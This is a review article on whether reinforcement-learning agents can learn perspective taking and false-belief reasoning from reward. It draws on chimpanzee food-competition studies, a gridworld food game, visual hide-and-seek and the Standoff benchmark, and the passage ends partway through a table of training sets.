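# Learning social and perspective-taking behaviour in AI agents from reward signals

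## Reinforcement learning, other agents and theory of mind

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it has done. Without showing it the right moves, a training procedure adjusts the agent towards actions that earned higher rewards. Engineers have used RL to train agents to play Go and chess, pick up objects with robot arms and play video games from the score alone, and they now use it on language models too. Researchers disagree about whether reward alone can also teach an agent to take account of others, who have their own view of a scene and their own aims.

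### The learning loop

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the decision-maker (including a robot's own body), then produces the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent can base its choice on its whole history of observations and actions. Its rule for choosing is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The agent has to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

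An agent is in a corridor, with food three squares to its right. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, and reaching the food adds 1. An untrained policy steps left or right at random. If the agent walks straight to the food, its return is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it first steps left and then walks straight to the food, it takes five steps and its return is 0.5. Training makes the actions in the better runs more likely, and after enough episodes the agent heads right every time. It may have learned where the food is, but it may just as well have learned to go right, since both give the same return as long as the food stays in the same place.

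### Other agents in the environment

Now put a stronger agent at the far end of the corridor, one that takes any food it sees. The best move for the weaker agent depends on something it cannot observe, namely whether the other has noticed the food. The usual formal frame for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game:

⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, O⟩

N is the set of players and S is the set of possible states of the world. Player *i* has actions Aᵢ. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the players' actions. Rᵢ is player *i*'s reward, which also depends on everyone's actions. Ωᵢ is the set of observations player *i* can receive, and O gives the probability of each, so two players in the same state may see different parts of it. The game is purely cooperative if all the rewards are identical, and purely competitive if two players' rewards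 always sum to zero. Most situations outside the laboratory lie in between, where there can be social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

The game's definition does not include beliefs or intentions. A policy that tracks what a co-player knows is one of many possible policies, and the definition does not distinguish it from the others.

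The simplest way to train in such a game is to treat co-players as part of the environment, as Silver and colleagues do. But the co-players may be learning too. Suppose the stronger agent begins by wandering aimlessly, and the weaker one learns that food in plain view is safe to take. Then the stronger one learns to rush for food, and food in plain view is no longer safe. The best policy for each agent changes as the others learn, so the mathematical guarantees that single-agent learning will settle on a good policy no longer hold.

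### Theory of mind and its tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others see, know, believe and want, and to use that information. According to Leslie (1994), David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978 for predicting and explaining what agents do in terms of their mental states. An agent can predict a co-player's behaviour without acting well on the prediction, and some researchers call these two abilities literal and functional theory of mind. Developmental psychologists have instead divided theory of mind by the kind of mental state involved, because children learn to reason about some kinds years before others.

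Visual perspective taking is among the simplest theory-of-mind abilities. Surtees, Samson and Apperly give the usual distinction between two levels, which goes back to the psychologist John Flavell. Level 1 is judging whether another person sees an object, and level 2 is judging how that person sees it. If a card with a 6 on it lies on a table, you need only level 1 to know that the person opposite can see the card, but you need level 2 to know that it looks like a 9 to them.

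Moll and Tomasello (2006) tested level 1 perspective-taking without asking the child to describe anything. An adult came into a room searching for an object. One object was in plain view, and a barrier hid another from the adult but not from the child. Since the adult was still searching, he presumably had not seen the object he wanted, so the sensible choice was to hand him the hidden one. Children did this at 24 months but not at 18 months. In a control condition, the children showed no preference for the hidden toy. Level 2 develops later. Earlier work had put it between four and five years, but in the experiments in *How does it look?* (2011), 36-month-olds recognised how an object looked to an adult who saw it through a colour filter.

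A false belief, meaning another agent's belief that the observer knows to be wrong, has become the standard test case for theory of mind. As long as other people's beliefs are true, an observer can predict them fairly well from the state of the world, without considering their minds. If a belief is false, this method gives a different answer from reasoning about the person's mind.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a puppet play on this principle in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) used a version now known as the Sally-Anne test to compare autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look. Control questions establish that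 the child knows where the marble really is, and a child who answers with that location, "the box", fails. By the age of four, most non-autistic children say "the basket", and so do most children with Down's syndrome, according to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism*.

Leslie (2000) points out that the right answer depends on both Sally's desire for the marble and her false belief about where it is. Yet a child could also pass by using the rule that people go back to where they left things, so psychologists have built variants in which that rule fails. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 21 such tasks with a view to using them on AI, describes one in which Sally wants to look in a container that does not hold the object. Because of her false belief, she goes to the box, where the object is.

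### Food competition among chimpanzees

The Sally-Anne test depends on language, so it cannot be used with animals or simple simulated agents. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, instead recommended a series of chimpanzee experiments to AI researchers, partly because the chimpanzees' goal of getting food translates directly into a reward.

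Chimpanzees had done badly in earlier tests of whether they understood what others could see. When they could beg from either of two humans, they chose indiscriminately between one who could see them and one with a bucket over her head. Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, suspected that the set-up was to blame, since chimpanzees normally compete with each other for food and do not get hints about it from people. They placed a dominant and a subordinate animal in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, where an experimenter set out two pieces of food. The dominant took almost everything it could see and reach. In the critical trials, one piece lay behind a small barrier, visible only from the subordinate's side, and subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one in the open. The experimenters gave subordinates a short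 head start so that they had to choose before the dominant entered and could not simply watch which way it went.

Those results concern what a competitor sees at the moment. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, went on to what a competitor had seen earlier. A single piece of fruit now lay behind one of two cloth barriers, again on the subordinate's side, and the subordinate always watched the experimenter put it there. The dominant's experience varied:

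| Condition | What the dominant saw |
|---|---|
| Informed | The food going behind a barrier, and any later move |
| Uninformed | Nothing, because its door was closed |
| Misinformed | The food going behind one barrier, but not its later move to the other |

When choosing, the subordinate saw the same scene in every condition, with two barriers, one piece of food and a closed door opposite. Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings. They obtained more of the food when the dominant was uninformed than when it was informed, and more when it was misinformed than when it had watched the move. In each comparison, eight of the nine showed this difference and the other showed none. Performance did not change over four sessions, which is evidence against the animals having learned a cue during the experiment. The results were less clear for how often they held back from the barriers. This differed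 significantly between the uninformed condition and its control, but the difference for the misinformed condition did not reach statistical significance.

In a second experiment, one dominant watched the food being hidden, and on some trials the experimenters then replaced that dominant with another that had not watched. Subordinates did better against the newcomer, so they were apparently keeping track of who had seen what. In a third experiment, the dominant had seen only one of two pieces of food being hidden, but subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attributed this, after the fact, to the changed nature of the competition. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello gave that explanation some support in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, where they replicated the main finding of 2000 and found that it depended heavily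 on the space in which the animals competed.

Even on the strongest interpretation, the results don't show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs. A dominant that is wrong about where the food is and one that has no idea are both safer to compete with than one that knows, so a subordinate that could only tell knowledge from ignorance would pass the test. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Josep Call and Michael Tomasello's similar later conclusion that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense but probably do not understand false beliefs.

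Michelson and colleagues report a more basic objection, raised by Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli in 2007, that competitive feeding cannot distinguish theory of mind from problem solving that makes no reference to minds. For example, a subordinate could follow the rule "leave food alone if a dominant who is here now was facing it when it was put down", which requires it only to see who was present, which way they faced and where the food was. It would then avoid food in the informed condition, take it in the other two, and be less cautious when a new dominant replaced the old one. Giving the subordinate a head start does not rule out this explanation, because it only stops the subordinate from reading the dominant's behaviour at the moment of choice, and the rule depends on earlier behaviour.

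Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, replied that such rules look ad hoc, because each new result requires another rule and there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. This reply is fair for chimpanzees but much weaker for an RL agent, which may have played the same game a million times, with a reward after each, and so had exactly the experience needed to learn such a rule.

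One way to address the objection is a test in which no visible cue reveals the answer. Karg and colleagues (2015) describe a study in which infants tried on blindfolds that all looked opaque, although some were see-through. An experimenter then put one on and turned towards an object. Infants who had worn the opaque kind followed her gaze less, and they could have known only from their own experience that she saw nothing. Karg and colleagues built a similar test for chimpanzees. However, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* acknowledges that most non-verbal tests still cannot distinguish mind-reading from behaviour-reading.

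### The claim that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues hold that intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that an agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually collect more reward, so "if an environment needs social intelligence", maximising reward will produce it. For example, a squirrel whose only goal is to satisfy its hunger may end up bluffing about where its nuts are, because otherwise other squirrels steal them.

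They make a strong claim, hypothesising that social abilities emerge in the service of some other goal, without being rewarded directly. A designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it, so an agent that earned a point for each correct answer about Sally would be weak evidence for this hypothesis. They also think that reward can lead to better play than game theorists' usual solution, the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which averages zero points against any opponent. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a point per round on average, and a reward-maximising agent will learn to do this.

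However, it can do so without understanding its opponent. A tally of which move has won most often is enough, and this is the main reason to doubt the claim. Training adjusts a policy based on its actions and the rewards that followed. Two policies that act the same way receive the same rewards, even if one represents what a competitor can see and the other follows the kind of rule Penn and Povinelli describe. Silver and colleagues could reply that their claim is about behaviour, and that a rule which gave the right action in every situation would be social intelligence by any useful standard. But no training run contains every situation, and the two policies may act differently in those it left out.

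The evidence in "Reward is enough" does not bear directly on perspective-taking. Its main example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both players in Go see the whole board, so the game gives an agent no chance to learn about differences in what players can see. The paper also gives no guarantee of how much experience learning will take, and it acknowledges that the abilities an agent acquires will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's built-in biases.

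Critics have challenged the hypothesis on several grounds. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single number can represent everything intelligence requires. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains social intelligence or several of the other abilities on the list. Aru and Vicente had earlier compared RL agents with infants. Babies are born ready to attend to faces, speech and gaze direction, which steers their learning towards other people from the start, but RL agents lack this readiness unless somebody builds it in. Aru and Vicente concluded that scaling up the algorithms of 2018 would most likely not produce human-level theory of mind, though they expected agents to learn some of its simpler parts from reward.

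An environment gives an agent a reason to learn a social skill only if simpler rules earn less reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each correct decision about whether to go for food that a competitor may also see. In 95 of every 100 episodes, the competitor sees the food whenever it faces it, but in the other five a wall blocks its view. An agent that works out what the competitor sees averages 1.00, while one that only checks which way the competitor faces averages 0.95. The incentive to learn perspective taking is that difference of 0.05, which disappears if the designer leaves out the wall. Silver and colleagues expect sophisticated abilities in rich environments, where such exceptions are so common that an agent would soon lack the capacity for a separate rule for each. Most environments in which researchers have trained agents are far smaller.

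## Learning what another agent can see

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) built one of these small environments, modelled on the chimpanzees' food competition, to find out whether an agent could learn from reward to judge what a competitor sees. Two of the team, Jaan Aru and Raul Vicente, had recommended the chimpanzee experiments to AI researchers two years earlier.

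### A food game on a grid

The game places a subordinate agent, a dominant agent and one piece of food on a square grid. Only the subordinate moves or learns. A fixed rule sets its reward according to whether the food is in the dominant agent's field of view.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Subordinate eats food that the dominant sees | −1000 |
| Subordinate eats food that the dominant does not see | +1000 |
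| Each time step | −0.1 |

The penalty stands in for the punishment that a subordinate chimpanzee could expect. An episode ends when the subordinate eats, or after 100 steps.

The subordinate starts somewhere in the leftmost column, facing east. The dominant and the food appear on two random squares of the same 5 × 5 area, and the dominant faces one of four directions. On a grid 11 squares wide, that makes 11 × 4 × 25 × 24 = 26,400 starting layouts.

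Nothing blocks the view on this grid, and both agents see everything within the 180 degrees in front of them. It is therefore easy to calculate what the dominant sees from its position, the direction it faces and the position of the food. If it faces north, for example, it sees food to its north but not food to its south.

### What the reward pays for

If the dominant agent sees the food in half of all episodes, a subordinate that always eats gains 1000 points in one half and loses 1000 in the other, so it averages about −1 after the small penalty for walking to the food. A subordinate that never eats loses 0.1 points on each of 100 steps and ends on −10. One that eats only food the dominant agent can't see scores about 999 in half the episodes and −10 in the rest, for an average of about 494.5.

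More generally, if the subordinate eats in a fraction *h* of the safe episodes and a fraction *m* of the unsafe ones, then its average reward, leaving out the small cost of time, is

½ × 1000*h* − ½ × 1000*m* = 500(*h* − *m*)

Eating more often helps only if the extra meals fall mostly in safe episodes, and the subordinate needs information about what the dominant sees to identify those episodes. With only some of this information, it can still earn part of the reward. For example, it could use the dominant's direction and the food's position but ignore where the dominant stands. If the dominant faces north and the food is in the southern rows of the area, the food is probably behind the dominant. Based on a count of the layouts, the best rule of this kind earns roughly half the maximum. The incentive to use all three facts is therefore very large, unlike the 0.05-point incentive in the wall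 example.

The network estimates the return from each action. Early in training, stepping onto the food sometimes brings +1000 and sometimes −1000. Without using information about the dominant, the network's best estimate is the average, about 0, which is wrong by about 1000 points every time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, and the two outcomes differ only in whether the dominant could see the food.

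This makes the game a weak test of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, because it rewards the social judgement almost directly. Whenever the subordinate reaches the food, the reward is negative if the dominant could see the food and positive if it could not. The dominant also does not need to be an agent. The problem would be the same if a floodlight lit half the grid and the subordinate were penalised for eating in the light.

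### The network

At each step, the network receives four grids of zeros and ones. Three mark the positions of the dominant, the subordinate and the food. The fourth marks the squares the subordinate can currently see, and is needed because the other grids leave out anything outside its view. Separate inputs give the directions the agents face. The subordinate therefore only has to combine these facts, without recognising a competitor or working out its gaze from an image.

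A convolutional layer slides six small filters over the grids to pick up local patterns. Two more layers, of 32 units each, combine these patterns with the directions. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 128 cells then carries information from one step to the next. The subordinate needs this memory because it turns as it walks and may lose sight of the food or the dominant.

The output stage is a dueling Q-network. It calculates the value Q of taking action *a* in situation *s* from two separate estimates:

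Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − max A(s, a′)]

V is the value of the situation, and A is the advantage of each action. The network subtracts the best action's advantage from each action's advantage, so the bracket is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Separating the two suits the game because whether the food is safe makes a difference of about 1000 points, while a step in the wrong direction and back loses 0.2 points if later rewards count in full.

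Labash and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million steps and repeated the training with seven random seeds. All of the agent's actions were random at first, and the random share fell to a tenth over the first three quarters of training. When the agent did not act at random, it took the action with the highest Q.

### Egocentric and allocentric encoding

Labash and colleagues mainly asked which way of describing the scene makes the task easier to learn. An allocentric description gives each object's position independently of the viewer, like a map with north always at the top. An egocentric description gives positions relative to the viewer, so the whole scene rotates when the viewer turns. Animals perceive the world egocentrically, but their brains convert the information to allocentric form in structures such as the hippocampus. Taking another's perspective seems to require setting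 one's own aside, so they expected the allocentric form to help.

They first took walking out of the task, removed the LSTM layer, and trained the rest of the network by supervised learning, with the correct answers supplied, to tell from the opening scene whether the dominant saw the food. With allocentric input, the network passed 90% accuracy after four passes through the data and was close to perfect after 20. With egocentric input, it reached only about 83% after 20 passes.

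Part of this gap may come from how often the same input recurs. On the map, the answer depends on which of 4 × 25 × 24 = 2,400 combinations of direction and positions is present, and each combination looks the same wherever the subordinate starts. From the subordinate's position, the same combination looks different for each starting row. Labash and colleagues held out a fifth of the layouts for validation, but unless they held out whole combinations, the allocentric network had already been trained on almost every combination with the subordinate on another square, and could have scored well by memorising them.

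The result reversed when agents had to learn from reward and walk to the food. Labash and colleagues also varied the actions. Allocentric actions move the agent north, south, east or west, and egocentric actions move it forward, backward, left or right. Only the agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions learned the task well. It took the food in 93.4% of the episodes where this was safe and avoided it in 99.3% of those where it was not. The agent with allocentric vision and actions scored 78.5% and 95.9%, and the one with allocentric vision and egocentric actions did about as well. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions took the food in only 32.6% of the safe episodes.

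An agent that never moved would score 100% on avoidance, so the avoidance figures are less impressive than they look. Under the formula above, which corrects for this, the best agent earns about 500 × (0.934 − 0.007) = 463 points per episode, and the fully allocentric one earns about 372.

The reversal comes from how the agent walks. With egocentric vision and actions, an agent only has to go forward to reach food straight ahead. If its actions are compass directions, it still sees the food ahead but does not know which compass direction that is, because the egocentric input leaves out its heading. It always starts facing east, so it could in principle keep track of its turns in memory, but it evidently learned this badly.

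Labash and colleagues also attribute the weaker results with allocentric vision to the need to account for the agent's heading. This explanation fits the agent with egocentric actions better than the agent with compass actions, because if the food is to the north, moving north is right whichever way the agent faces. The agent with compass actions does still have to compare two changing positions, its own and the food's, whereas an agent with egocentric vision is always at the same point in its view.

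In the abstract of the paper's first version, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite, that agents learned perspective taking more readily from allocentric information. But every agent in that version moved up, down, left or right, so the egocentric agent combined egocentric vision with movement in fixed directions, the pairing that later did worst. It coped when the food and the dominant stayed in fixed places and only the dominant's direction varied, but failed once the food could appear in different places. In the full game, the allocentric agent took 75% of the safe food and avoided 90% of the unsafe food. The egocentric agent failed at least partly because it could not steer, which its score alone could not distinguish from an inability to take another's perspective.

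### Looking inside the network

A linear probe is one way to separate them. It is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact about the scene from the activity of one layer of a trained network, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds, the fact can be recovered from a weighted sum of that layer's activity.

Labash and colleagues fitted linear probes at each layer to predict whether the dominant saw the food, and the probes succeeded for three of the four agents. Accuracy rose from the raw input to a peak around the LSTM layer, then fell slightly near the output. This rise is partly because the network receives the directions only after the convolutional layer, so the earliest layers lack one of the three facts needed. The later layers have all three, but a linear probe can predict reliably from them only if the network has combined these facts, so the probes' success there is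 still some evidence that the networks worked out whether the dominant saw the food.

This is weaker evidence that the agents represented what the dominant saw. The dominant sees the food in exactly the episodes where the agent loses 1000 points for eating it, so a probe for "the dominant sees this food" is also a probe for "this food is bad". Finding out which the network had learned would require a game that separates the two, such as one where some dominants can see the food but cannot reach it. Labash and colleagues say the agents used simpler cues, and do not claim that they reconstructed the dominant's view.

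The link between being seen and being penalised is less direct in *Visual Hide and Seek*, in which Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to hide from a seeker in a three-dimensional room with obstacles. The hider saw only images from its own position. It earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 when the seeker caught it, and in most versions it earned nothing for staying out of view. The seeker followed a script, chasing the hider on sight and otherwise searching. After training, the researchers tested whether a probe could predict from the hider's network whether the seeker could see it.

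| Training condition | Probe accuracy, trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches along a fixed route | 75.2% | 64.4% |
| Seeker searches at random | 94.6% | 64.9% |
| Seeker searches at random, obstacles also vary | 95.0% | 71.2% |
| Fixed route, extra reward for staying out of view | 94.9% | 66.2% |
| Fixed route, same extra reward, faster hider | 63.2% | 60.0% |

Making the seeker unpredictable improved how well the network represented the hider's visibility as much as directly rewarding the hider for staying out of view. The direct reward had almost no effect on a hider that was fast enough to run away at the last moment. This agrees with the point about incentives, that an agent learns a skill when simpler ways of earning the reward fail. Chen and colleagues also propose an ideal degree of weakness, at which a hider learns most without losing so often that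 training breaks down, but they base this on a curve through seven training conditions, which is weak evidence.

The hider's problem is also easier in one respect, because a clear line of sight runs both ways. If the hider can see the front of the seeker, it can conclude that the seeker sees the hider too. The subordinate on the grid has to work out whether the dominant can see a third object, the food.

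### Level 0 perspective taking

Children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks, which ask whether another individual sees an object, without training on those tasks. Labash and colleagues trained their agents extensively, and only on this kind of task. Training lasted 20 million steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so the agents went through at least 200,000 episodes and met each of the 2,400 combinations more than 80 times on average. The final test covered all the possible starting layouts, the same set used in training. The researchers therefore call the result level 0 perspective taking, which they define as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training".

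An agent could meet this definition and still fail in an unfamiliar situation, such as one with a new barrier, a second dominant agent or a narrower field of view. The researchers proposed harder tests of generalisation, and tasks that depend on what the other agent saw earlier. The later environment Standoff provides such tasks.

Much of the later work on agents that act has avoided the problem by building in the other agent's viewpoint. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) trained agents to hide objects from a seeker in simulated rooms. They saw little evidence that standard recurrent networks could do the if-then reasoning that perspective taking needs, so they made the hider test each candidate place by running an imaginary seeker through its internal map and counting the steps until it found the object. In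 the training rooms, human seekers found 77% of the objects the agent hid and 80% of those people hid. In new rooms they found 90% of the agent's objects, so the skill carried over only partly, even with this help.

Other systems rely less on reward to learn what another agent can see. In *HAVEN*, Chauhan, Conover and Bera (2025) train a robot navigator to reach a goal without enemies seeing it, and it loses reward while exposed. But a geometric routine works out the enemies' lines of sight, and the navigator receives the number of enemies that can see each possible destination as an input. The subordinate on the grid had to discover this information. In *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023) train a model to generate the images that a person in another position would see. The model learns from its prediction errors,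 not from reward, and in training it needs views that show everything relevant to the task. *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (2021) also explicitly models an opponent's view, in hide-and-seek between two robots.

Researchers have also found a harder way to test perspective taking, using vision-language models, which answer questions about images. According to *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people can judge whether somebody sees an object by quickly checking the line of sight, but judging how it looks to that person takes effort because they have to rotate the scene mentally. Most models fail at the second task without special training. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 103 models how a string of characters would look to an agent on the opposite side, like the card with the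 6 that looks like a 9. Most scored below chance, and in about three quarters of the errors the model gave the view from the camera.

Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, tested how far training with rewards can improve a model's perspective-taking. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on about 8,000 questions about spatial relations as seen from a given viewpoint, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They used GRPO, which scores each attempt at a question against the average of a group of attempts at the same question. Training with reward alone raised the model's accuracy on a separate benchmark, OmniSpatial, from 52.8% to 54.3%.

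A combined method did better. Xiao and colleagues first used labelled examples to teach the model to mark the front, left and up directions of a person or object in the picture, which a simple program then drew as arrows on the image. After this stage alone, accuracy fell to 40.9%, but training with reward then raised it to 58.0%. The gain was largest for imagined viewpoints, from 44.6% to 55.7%. Turning the arrows by 90 degrees lowered overall accuracy to 54.1%, so the model was evidently using them. Accuracy on questions from the camera's own viewpoint fell from 80.2% to 74.3%.

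*SpatialASM* (2026) also puts supervised training before GRPO. A program creates its questions by rendering a scene from four random viewpoints. The model has to match a view to the place it was taken from, or a described viewpoint to the right view. The program also generates the answers, so no human labels are needed.

This work only partly overcomes the level 0 limit. Xiao and colleagues' model improved on questions from a benchmark it had not trained on, a test the grid agents were never given. But reward alone added only 1.6 percentage points, and the best version still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The questions also specify which viewpoint to take, whereas the subordinate on the grid had to learn from its rewards that the dominant's viewpoint mattered.

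## Learning what another agent believes

In Labash and colleagues' food game, only the subordinate moves, so what the dominant can see does not change during the game. Beliefs, however, can depend on past events. If someone closes the dominant's door and then moves the food, the dominant will go to where the food used to be. The subordinate can predict this only if it remembers where the food was and when the door was open.

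Suppose a piece of food moves between closed boxes. Let xₜ be the box it enters at event *t*, and let vₜ be 1 if the other agent can see that event and 0 if it can't. If the other agent assumes that nothing changes while its view is blocked, then

the box it believes the food is in = xₖ, where *k* is the last event with vₜ = 1

The other agent has no belief if it saw none of the events, and a false belief if xₖ is not the box the food is in now. The learner needs a single value of v to judge what the other agent sees, but needs the history of both x and v to judge what it believes. The learner also has to set aside its own knowledge of where the food is, as *On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning* points out about false-belief tests.

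### A trial in Standoff

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) turns the chimpanzees' food competition into a benchmark for such judgements. A learner and an opponent face each other across a small grid with five boxes between them. Two treats of different sizes go into boxes and sometimes change places, and each is visible only briefly as it goes in or moves. An opaque wall blocks the opponent's view of some of these events. Curtains then hide the players from each other while each chooses a box. The opponent starts closer to the boxes, so it wins any box that both choose. It follows a fixed rule and goes for the best treat it has seen, in the box where it last saw it.

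In one of the harder trials, the learner should take the smaller treat even though the opponent has never seen the larger one:

| Event | Can the opponent see it? | Box A | Box B | What the opponent believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger treat goes into A | No | Larger | Empty | Nothing about either treat |
| The smaller treat goes into B | Yes | Larger | Smaller | The smaller treat is in B |
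| The treats swap places | No | Smaller | Larger | The smaller treat is in B |

The opponent goes to B for the smaller treat, the only one it knows of, and gets the larger one by accident. The learner's best choice is therefore A. A learner that always went for the larger treat would lose it to the opponent, as would one that followed the more sophisticated rule "take the larger treat if the opponent has not seen it". To choose correctly, the learner has to work out that the opponent wrongly believes the smaller treat is in B.

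### Nine states of belief

The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. The best choice in each follows from the opponent's rule:

| Opponent's belief about the larger treat | Where the opponent goes | Learner's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| True | To the larger treat | The smaller treat |
| False | To a box without the larger treat | The larger treat |
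| None | To where it thinks the smaller treat is, or to the nearest box if it knows of neither | The larger treat, unless the opponent is heading for it by accident |

In most trials, then, the learner only has to work out whether the opponent knows where the larger treat is. The best choice is usually the same whether the opponent has a false belief about that treat or no belief about it, as in the chimpanzee experiments. The content of a false belief matters in trials like the one above, where the opponent has never seen the larger treat and is wrong about the smaller one. In that state, it heads for the larger treat by accident in 34.5% of trials. Based on the benchmark's counts, these accidental choices occur in about 600 of the 23,520 trials with an opponent, or 2.6%. An overall score on Standoff therefore mostly measures whether a learner can tell knowledge from ignorance, so a researcher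 interested in false belief has to look at the scores for individual states.

Michelson and colleagues wanted tasks varied enough that a learner could not easily succeed with a separate rule for each situation, which is how Penn and Povinelli had explained the chimpanzees' success. They varied how many of the two placements the opponent sees, how many swaps follow and how many of those swaps it sees. With some special cases, such as the two treats swapping with each other, this gives 66 kinds of task. Varying which treat comes first, which one moves and which event the opponent misses gives 296 orderings of events. Differences in timing and in the boxes used bring the total to 47,040 trials, half of them without an opponent.

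### High scores and poor transfer

The researchers trained a convolutional LSTM, the same broad type of network that the subordinate used on the grid, with no parts designed for theory of mind. It took the five steps of a trial as input and then selected a box. Networks trained on the full range of trials reached at least 97% accuracy on those trials, compared with 20% for choosing a box at random.

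This shows that an ordinary network can fit the task, including the states where false beliefs matter, but not how it does so. Training used 1.28 million examples, so a network trained on all the trials with an opponent was shown each one about 54 times on average and could have memorised many. The networks did worst on tasks where the two treats swapped places twice and ended up where they began, which suggests that they had trouble just following the treats.

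Michelson and colleagues then trained networks on some states of belief and tested them on others. Accuracy was near perfect when the correct treat was the same size in the new state as in the old one, and low otherwise. One training set contained every trial without an opponent, plus those in which the opponent had true beliefs about both treats. Penn and Povinelli proposed similar training for animals, which would first learn to find food alone and then to leave the larger portion to a dominant animal. Networks trained on this set did badly against uninformed and misinformed opponents.

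But the rule "take the larger treat if alone and the smaller one if not" fits every trial in that training set. Nothing in the set shows that an opponent can be wrong, or how it behaves when it is, whereas a chimpanzee would have met ignorant competitors before being tested. The failure is good evidence that the network did not learn to track beliefs by itself, but it does little to show that the network could not have learned to do so from more informative trials.

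Two other results point to shallow learning more generally. Networks trained on one set of trials without an opponent often did badly on other such trials, where the best choice is always the larger treat and beliefs are irrelevant. They had apparently learned to follow treats only through familiar sequences of events. The researchers also trained three networks only on opponents with two true beliefs, then tested them on opponents that were wrong about the smaller treat. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 24 percentage points, compared with an average of under 3 across the tests. The three networks had the same training set but differed in their random starting weights and in the order of the examples, so the training trials evidently did not determine which rule a network would learn.

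### Correct answers and rewards

All these networks learned by supervised learning, which adjusted them after each trial towards choosing the best of the five boxes, whichever one they had picked. Reward gives less information. An RL agent that opens an empty box learns only that this box was a bad choice, and one that gets the smaller treat doesn't learn whether it could have had the larger one. The agent must also find its way to the boxes. The 97% result therefore doesn't show that an agent could learn Standoff from reward.

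The poor transfer is more relevant to RL. The best box is also the one that earns the most reward, so training an agent by reward on the same trials would favour a belief-tracking rule no more than supervised training did. The agent might still learn a different rule that fits the trials, especially if it had learned something useful in other games, and the supervised results cannot rule that out.

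Standoff can also run as an RL environment. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues warn in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* that if the rewards in this version are badly chosen, an agent may do best by always going for the smaller treat. With *n* boxes, they recommend making the larger treat worth more than *n* times the smaller one. Suppose the smaller treat is worth 1, and the opponent knows where the larger one is in half the trials and goes to an empty box in the rest. Always taking the smaller treat earns 1 per trial. If the larger treat is worth 1.2, an agent that tracks what the opponent knows earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.1, hardly more. If it is worth 6, the same agent earns 3.5. The researchers also suggest a small penalty for opening an empty box, to discourage guessing.

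### Replacing the parts one by one

When a network fails on a new state of belief, its final choice doesn't show whether it misjudged what the opponent saw, what the opponent concluded or what the opponent would do. To find out, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda built an agent from separate modules in a follow-up paper, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*. One chain of modules turns the treats the learner sees into a belief about where they are. A parallel chain works out which events the opponent could see, what it believes as a result and which box it will choose. The learner's decision module combines the two.

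The agent solved all the trials when every module used a hand-written rule. When any one of the modules for the opponent's beliefs, vision or decisions gave random output instead, accuracy fell if an opponent was present but stayed perfect if the learner was alone. On the trials with the most complicated beliefs, accuracy fell most when the random output came from the module for what the opponent can see.

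The researchers then replaced one module at a time with a small neural network. They had written the rules as smooth functions, so the error in the final choice of box could be passed back through them to train the network. The network never received correct answers about what the opponent saw or believed. This is still supervised learning, but it is closer to learning from reward because the training signal depends only on the outcome.

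There were four training sets, each containing the one before:

| Training set | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Solo | Trials without an opponent |
| Informed | Opponents with true beliefs about both treats |
| ToM-Simple | Opponents that saw no swap and know nothing of the larger treat, or of either treat |
| ToM-Complex | All other states of belief, including false beliefs |

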